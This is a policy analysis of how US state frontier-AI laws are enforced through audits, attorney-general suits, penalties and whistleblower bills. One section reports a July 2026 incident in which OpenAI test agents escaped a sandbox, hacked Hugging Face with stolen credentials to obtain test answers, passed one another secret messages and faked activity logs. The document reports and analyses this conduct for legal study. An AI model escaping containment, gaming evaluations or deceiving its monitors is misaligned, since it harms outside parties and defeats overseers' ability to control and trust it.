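Others seem to have paid for an audit and then kept it private. Several auditors said in interviews for a related study that clients had done this. An employer could sensibly do so because a published ratio below 0.8 might help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of losing such a case. All but nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were at least 0.8, as one would expect if employers hid the worst results.

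For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Slightly more than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, a less favorable result than in the earlier, smaller sample. They found 25 reports for 2023, but could find a report from the following year for only 13 of those.

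In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor also did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Even a small gap in this data can change the result. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women, the rate for women would be 45 / 120 = 37.5 percent and the ratio 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues assumed the worst case for every gap and found that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

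Some auditors used invented data. The city allows test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator. The resulting ratio does not measure how the software treats real people.

Enforcement has been weak as well. By September 2024 the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), although some employers had stopped using the software to avoid the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, which found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

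The city waited for complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and those who do complain may not reach the right office, since 75 percent of the Comptroller's staff's test calls went to the wrong place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that, according to the Comptroller, city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group.

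DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stronger enforcement, but the commitment came from the city.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its revenue and computing thresholds make it much harder for a company to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and so few companies qualify that someone would probably notice a missing report. The maximum penalty is also higher. But a developer in Illinois has the same reason as an employer in New York to hide a damaging finding, and can try to redact it. The Comptroller's results also suggest that an attorney general's office will need people who can read an audit report critically, since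 the city's staff missed most of the problems even at the companies they chose to check.

### Delegated checks that failed

In the following cases, someone did carry out the required check and still missed a serious problem.

**Breast implants.** The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP needed a private certifier's approval to sell the implants in Europe, so it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited the factory eight times over about a decade and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

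PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. The court held that certifiers had no general duty under EU law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to the makers of such devices at least once every five years.

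An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by reading the testing policy without asking for the raw results. Logs of computing time might be the equivalent of PIP's purchase records, because they would show whether a test that supposedly took three weeks had run at all.

**Boeing.** The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. About 1,500 did this work while the 737 MAX was being developed, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report, 39 percent of those who answered a 2016 company survey had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

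After the early safety assessment, Boeing gave the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes much more power to push the nose down. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change before they certified the aircraft. The FAA relied on Boeing to report changes, and the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and bans managers from interfering with them.

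An outside auditor is more independent than a Boeing engineer, but late changes are a problem for both. A developer might alter a model's safeguards after safety tests and give the auditor only the original results. The auditor should therefore ask which version staff tested and compare it with the released version.

In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor check it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC. For the two years to February 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users.

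Yet an app developer had passed the data of up to 87 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A newspaper had reported the basic story in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed. PwC had tested the controls that Facebook's management described, in a program Facebook had designed. So PwC could give a favorable opinion even though the program did not stop other companies from misusing data they got from Facebook.

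The Facebook case is the most similar to an Illinois compliance audit, in which the developer's own framework determines most of what the auditor examines. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the assessment rules. The assessor must now collect and test evidence itself and may not rely primarily on management's claims, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Illinois gives its auditors access to the developer's materials but does not specify how much they must verify. An auditor who accepted a manager's written assurance that a biological-weapons test took place would repeat PwC's mistake.

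### The Illinois and California rules against this evidence

The table compares the two states' rules with the features this evidence supports. The California column covers the registry law, AB 1405, which applies only if a developer chooses to have an audit or another law requires one.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor | Gujarat | No | No |
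| The money comes from a common fund or another party | Gujarat; supply chains | No, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No, but a fee that depended on the result would probably be illegal |
| Someone repeats or inspects a sample of audits | Gujarat; PCAOB inspections | No | No routine checks; the agency can investigate complaints |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Gujarat, as part of the package | No | No |
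| The auditor cannot sell consulting to the client | Enron | Unclear | Yes, if the work would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| New people take over the audit periodically | Supply chains | No | No limit on how long a firm can serve |
| The people doing the audit have training and experience | Supply chains | Partly: the firm must have experience with experts | No minimum; auditors disclose their certifications |
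| The auditor tests evidence directly and can visit without notice | PIP; Facebook | Partly: access to necessary materials, but no right to surprise visits | Left to the contract |
| A public body collects the reports in one place | Local Law 144 | Partly: two state offices get redacted copies, but each developer publishes its own | No: the registry lists auditors, not their reports |
| A public body looks for missing or poor audits | Local Law 144 | The attorney general can sue, but has no duty to check | No audit duty to enforce |

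In a market with only a handful of clients, repeating audits would be easier than assigning auditors at random. If only two or three firms were qualified, random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because each firm would expect to audit the same developers again soon. With five covered developers, a state could re-examine a fifth of them each year by paying a second team to repeat one audit chosen at random. The second team would need the same records as the first, so the Illinois legislature would first have to give the state a right to see them without redactions.

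## Bringing an attorney-general case

A developer pays no penalty over an employee's report or an auditor's finding unless an attorney general sues. To do that, the office has to learn of the problem, get the developer's documents, match the facts to a violation that carries a penalty, and prove its case in court. The AI statutes list the violations and cap the penalties, but the attorney general has to rely on older laws for most of the rest of the process.

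If a developer skips the biological-weapons test it promised, the attorney general might hear of it from an employee or, in Illinois, from a redacted audit report. The next step would be to subpoena the test plan, the results and the record of the release decision. Neither California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) nor Illinois's Act contains a subpoena clause. But a general California statute lets the attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit and ask a court to enforce the demand.

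The office would also need the framework as it stood on the day of the release. Anyone who suspects a breach should save a dated copy before the developer changes the framework. In court, the attorney general would presumably have to meet the ordinary civil standard by showing that the breach more likely than not happened.

### The violations that carry a penalty

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that:

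1. fails to publish or send a compliant document that the law requires, such as its framework, a transparency report or a regular summary of the risks from internal use;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework;
3. fails to report a critical safety incident;
4. breaks its own framework.

In Illinois, failing to have an independent audit is also a violation. A California court can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the cap is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and Illinois both tie the amount to the "severity of the violation", but neither lists factors for courts to use in judging it.

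In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency can impose a smaller penalty without the attorney general. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a yearly statement with the agency naming its main owners and contacts, and pay its share of the cost of running the Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the agency can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or wrong, after notice and a hearing.

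A developer accused of making a false statement has a defense if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a transparency report might falsely claim that a test took place. The defense should succeed if the testing team told the report's author that the test had happened and the author had no reason to doubt them. It should fail if the author had seen an email about the test being cancelled, or published the claim without asking anyone.

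The defense covers only statements. A developer that skips a promised test by honest mistake has still violated its framework, although a court could treat the violation as less severe and set a lower penalty.

### What counts as one violation

None of this specifies how a court should count violations. If a developer skips a promised test for three models, that could be one violation or three. A false claim that stays on a website for 60 days could be one violation, 60, or one for each customer who read it. In the Illinois wording, "subsequent violation" could mean any violation after the first, or only one committed after a court has penalized the developer. For five violations proved in a single lawsuit, the maximum would be $13 million on the first reading and probably $5 million on the second.

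California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court reviewed a penalty for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations, largely by estimating how many misleading communications the company had sent, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. The appeals court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million but accepted most of the count.

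Illinois's Supreme Court went further in 2023, ruling that a company could violate the state's biometric privacy law again each time it scanned the same employee's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle, the defendant, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

Those laws set low penalties per violation, which makes a high count easier to accept. A judge who could impose $1 million each time would probably hesitate to count every reader of a web page as a separate violation. But courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, so the attorney general can argue for counting each model and each broken promise separately.

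Illinois puts the penalties it collects into a fund attached to the attorney general's office, so a successful case may help to pay for the next one. SB 53 doesn't specify where California's penalties go, so by default they would presumably join the state's general revenue. California's attorney general would then have to fund expensive technical investigations from the office's ordinary budget.

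### How much the caps deter

OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Its revenue has grown since, so the cap is now an even smaller share of it.

The table shows how many separate violations an attorney general would have to prove to reach a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the percentage that EU law uses for providers of general-purpose models. It assumes that each violation draws the maximum penalty and that, in New York and Illinois, every violation after the first counts as a later one.

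| Yearly revenue | 3% of revenue | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million | 15 | 6 |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 600 | 201 |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 1,500 | 501 |

The penalties therefore matter most to companies that barely qualify as large. For the leading developers, paying them can cost less than complying. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If it lost 1 percent of that by waiting another week to finish a safety test, the delay would cost $3.8 million, nearly four times California's maximum penalty of $1 million for skipping the test. If the company had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000.

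This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost customers, and the embarrassment of a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules. Together, these may well hurt the company more than the penalty. But the lost customers and embarrassment depend on publicity, and a developer can often settle before a court makes a finding.

### Testing the Hugging Face attack against the definition

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, was the first hard test of these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a computing environment with no direct access to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service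 that fetched software packages, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Within weeks of the attack, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared it with the definition of a critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. The table repeats the comparison with facts that came out later.

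| Part of the definition | The attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | The agents were after test answers, and nobody reported an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed pathway, but the known harm is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
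| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury | No |
| Deception, part 1: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Probably |
| Deception, part 2: this happens outside a test designed to provoke it | The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI | Probably |
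| Deception, part 3: the way it happens shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without human direction, but did limited damage | Unclear |

An incident is reportable only if it meets all three parts of the deception item. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The detail about the logs comes from METR's investigation, as reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That detail makes the first part much easier to prove, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than its monitoring.

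The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. The exclusion would not cover a hacking test in which a model unexpectedly deceives its developer. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic-risk requirement is the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute describes. They add that nearly any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage. The opposing argument is that the requirement depends on what the behavior demonstrates, not on what it caused. An AI system that escapes, coordinates with copies of itself and attacks a stranger's servers has demonstrated two of the three pathways to catastrophe.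 The attorney general would still have to show that the risk was materially higher than before. The statute sets no baseline for that comparison, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

The wider definition in California's Labor Code would not change the result. It has the same injury requirement for loss of control and the same deception item. It also covers a theft of model weights that causes only property loss, but even if the agents had committed such a theft, OpenAI would not have had to report it, because the narrower definition in the Business and Professions Code governs reporting.

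### Whether OpenAI had to tell the state

Developers file incident reports with the California Office of Emergency Services, through the unit described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Jonathan Snow, one of the Office's deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

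OpenAI could have filed a report anyway. The public doesn't know whether it did, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that contact may not have included a report.

Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings, so the Office may not have known about the faked logs. Its view does not bind a court, and the attorney general, not the Office, can sue for an unreported incident. But OpenAI could point out that the state's experts thought no report was due. SB 53 has no good-faith defense for a missing report, so the Office's view wouldn't excuse a violation, but it would be a strong argument for a small penalty.

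Another difficulty would be establishing when the reporting deadline began. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but that is not the same as discovering an incident. Illinois's 72-hour deadline will start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly.

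Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Arnold and Llerena propose a simpler fix than reviving it. They would make loss of control and the theft of a model reportable even when nobody is hurt, and also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They point out that the purpose of a report is to find out how serious an event was, so it makes little sense to require the developer to establish that first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

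### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against *misalignment* (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for any model at that level, and said OpenAI had released this one without them.

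OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It believed this model could not. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The dispute shows what a case over a framework would involve. The facts seem largely agreed, so a court would mostly have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 has no rule that an ambiguous promise must be interpreted against the developer that wrote it. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the maximum penalty for that breach is $1 million.

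A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The investigation he discussed, into sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, falls under other laws.

After the Hugging Face attack, states with no frontier AI law moved first. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the start of October. He said in the announcement that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" not to carry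 out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws and not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns *public nuisance*, which is conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community.

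The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

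OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), it also said that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. But according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the power to demand documents was of little use until the state was ready to go to court. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

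Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of making misleading statements about safety. If those policies are part of the published framework, each breach could cost up to $1 million. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He probably chose the general laws because they allow such orders, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

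A case under the Unfair Competition Law would also avoid any argument about catastrophic risk. The state is asking for only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but there is no cap on the total. At that rate, 240,000 violations would bring the penalty to $600 million, and the trial judge counted about that many violations against Johnson & Johnson. If a court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, the penalty could be much larger than under SB 53. The attorney general would first have to prove that the statements were misleading, and then persuade the court to count violations that way.

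The attorney general could still use SB 53 indirectly in such a case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. This might even allow a case against smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's own penalty clause does not cover.

As of mid-November 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. This may be partly because officials can't easily tell who is breaking it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

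Three reports due around the start of 2027 may help: the Department of Technology's review of the definitions, the attorney general's summary of employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services' summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Office might have no incidents to describe, because there are so few developers and the definition is so narrow. If it reports none after a year in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times, that would be the clearest evidence yet that the definition is too narrow.

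The definition may change before anyone litigates it. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

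### How attorneys general have used similar powers

A year without a penalty is not unusual for a new law of this kind. California's attorney general could enforce the state's consumer privacy law from July 2020, but announced the first settlement, with the cosmetics chain Sephora, more than two years later.

| Company | Date | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million |
| DoorDash | February 2024 | $375,000 |
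| Tilting Point Media | June 2024 | $500,000 |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million |
| Sling TV | October 2025 | $530,000 |
| Jam City | November 2025 | $1.4 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million |

These seven settlements total about $8.3 million, an average of $1.2 million each. The sums are small for a company like Disney, but the companies also had to change how they handle personal data. Investigators could find many of the violations from outside by visiting a website, switching on a signal that opts them out of data sales, and checking whether the site still passed their data to advertisers. Nobody can discover a skipped safety test that way, so AI cases will probably be slower and rarer unless employees or auditors supply the evidence.

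In 2009 Congress let state attorneys general sue over breaches of HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records, but it set the penalty too low. Damages were capped at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same rule. Connecticut still brought the first case in 2010, against the insurer Health Net, which had lost a disk drive with the records of hundreds of thousands of state residents. The case settled for $250,000.

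States obtained more than the low cap allowed by adding claims under their own consumer laws and by suing together. They did not file the first multistate lawsuit under HIPAA until December 2018, against a medical software company that settled for $900,000. In 2020 the insurer Anthem agreed to pay $39.5 million to more than 40 states over a data breach that affected nearly 79 million people, after settling with the federal regulator for $16 million. Attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois could pool their experts and evidence in the same way, since their AI laws share most of their wording.

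Texas has produced both the largest and the most relevant results. Its biometric privacy law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. In 2022 Texas accused Meta of collecting face scans from photographs on Facebook without consent, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The Texas maximum is one-fortieth of California's cap for AI violations, but it can lead to a very large settlement if each affected person might count as a separate violation. An AI developer that fails to follow its framework may not have affected any identifiable person, so the number of violations would usually be small.

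The other Texas case involved no money but was much closer to the subject of the AI laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used AI to summarize patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised that the software invented something serious less than once in 100,000 times, which it called the "severe hallucination rate". The attorney general alleged this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures or to have an independent auditor check them.

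That case used an ordinary consumer protection law, so a state does not need an AI statute to challenge a false safety claim made to customers. SB 53 is most useful when a developer has deceived only the public or the state, or has broken a promise without misleading anyone.

Attorneys general are now using the same general laws against chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and deceptive practices, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users by November. Voters readily understand cases that involve injured people, so an attorney general with limited staff might reasonably give them priority over a case about a skipped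 test that has hurt nobody.

### Whether private parties should be able to sue

Illinois denies any private right of action, whereas California's SB 53 reserves only the *penalty* to the attorney general. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) nevertheless interprets SB 53 as allowing private suits only over retaliation. But California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private person sue over a breach of another statute if the breach cost them money or property. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under the federal statute involved. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety claim might bring a similar suit over a breach of SB 53. They could win at most a refund and an order to stop the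 breach, so few people would sue except as a group.

People who suffer harm can already sue under ordinary injury law. Reuters counts more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in British Columbia. But such suits cannot enforce a framework when nobody has been hurt, and the safety laws exist largely to catch problems before they cause harm.

The face-scan cases allow an unusually direct comparison of private and attorney-general enforcement, because Illinois lets individuals sue over biometric privacy while Texas leaves it to the attorney general. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015, and the company settled for $650 million in 2021. Texas did not sue the company until 2022, seven years after the Illinois residents, in its first case under a law that had been in force for more than a decade. The attorney general eventually won more than twice as much money, but it went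 to the state, while the people represented in the Illinois case received several hundred dollars each.

The White Castle case shows a danger of private suits, since damages for fingerprint scans that had caused no obvious injury could have ruined the company. An attorney general can decline to bring a case like that, while a private lawyer paid from the proceeds has less reason to decline. Private suits over AI frameworks could also let rivals demand one another's test records, and they would give every developer another reason to promise as little as possible.

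Those are good reasons not to offer large damages to anyone who finds a broken promise, but they do not justify leaving the decision to sue entirely to one elected official, who may lack staff, have other priorities or prefer not to fight a major local employer. The federal Clean Water Act offers a compromise by letting citizens affected by illegal pollution sue after giving the government and the polluter 60 days' notice. They generally cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the violation in court, and any penalty goes to the Treasury.

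A similar rule for AI would have given Bonta 60 days to act on the Midas Project's complaint, after which the group could have asked a court to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Because the group could not have won damages, it would have had little reason to bring a weak case. Legislators would need to relax the usual requirement that the person suing has suffered harm, which state courts can apply more flexibly than federal ones. They would also need to require specific frameworks, as New York does, or developers would make their promises vaguer to reduce the new risk of lawsuits.

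## Federal bills and the threat to state enforcement

Two bills in Congress would change these checks nationwide. One would protect AI whistleblowers more widely than California or Illinois does. The other would create federal audits with more power than Illinois's, but would also stop states from enforcing much of their own frontier AI laws. The president has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

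### Who the whistleblower bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the first bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including a freelance red-teamer and a nurse who objects to how a hospital uses AI. Workers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. The bill would protect reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not to a journalist or an outside safety group.

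The report must concern either an *AI security vulnerability* or an *AI violation*. A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes groups supporting the bill, which argue that past disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

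The definition of an AI violation has two gaps. It covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported that a developer had broken its framework under SB 53 would also have to point to a danger, or rely on California's own protections. It also covers a failure to respond to a danger, but not the danger itself. If a worker reported a danger the day they found it, the employer could argue that there was no violation to report because it had not yet had time to respond. That argument would weaken the protection for reporting dangers, which Sayidali and colleagues call the bill's defining feature. Congress could prevent it by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does.

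### From the Labor Department to a jury

A worker who suffers retaliation would go through these steps:

1. The worker complains to the Labor Department, which applies the procedure and burdens of proof in the airline whistleblower law. This is the test that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Murray v. UBS*.
2. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court, unless they caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can ask for a jury.
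3. A worker who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

A researcher on a $300,000 salary who spent a year out of work would get about $600,000 in back pay before interest. The same researcher in Illinois would get about $320,000, including the extra sums available there.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives workers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the court case. Before suing, a worker must complain to the Labor Department. The airline law allows only 90 days for that complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline for it, so missing the 90 days would probably end the case. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed for the same reason.

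No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration first. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a company that cancelled a former employee's vested equity over a protected report would probably break the law. But it sets no penalty for putting a gag clause in a contract, and an employee who doesn't know the clause is void may obey it. The SEC, by contrast, can fine companies whose agreements discourage people from reporting to it.

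The bill offers no reward, although rewards have exposed fraud more effectively than protection alone. Legal 500 notes that a worker might still get one under the False Claims Act.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. In June, he and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say it extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

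They rate Grassley's bill as the strongest proposal so far, but argue that it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They want Congress to borrow remedies from other federal whistleblower laws, such as the rewards and the ban on gag clauses that already exist in finance.

### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the second bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June, but omits the draft's whistleblower protections.

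The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an outside compliance audit, in wording mostly identical to that of Illinois. It would also require an outside assessment of whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois does not require.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
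| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law and its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Do its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer | The developer, from organizations the government has licensed |
| Access to staff and systems | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
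| Who in government sees the full report | Nobody by right | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department | The under secretary and the U.S. Attorney General |

The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop developers from passing an audit by promising very little.

A licensed examiner, called an independent verification organization, would send each assessment to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it plans to fix any problems, and the examiner would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The under secretary could order another assessment to check the first, much like the back-checks in the Gujarat experiment. But developers would choose their own examiner, which the Gujarat researchers did not allow.

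The examiner must ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit very large risks. Suppose a model had $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so an examiner who only compared the two figures would have to approve the model.

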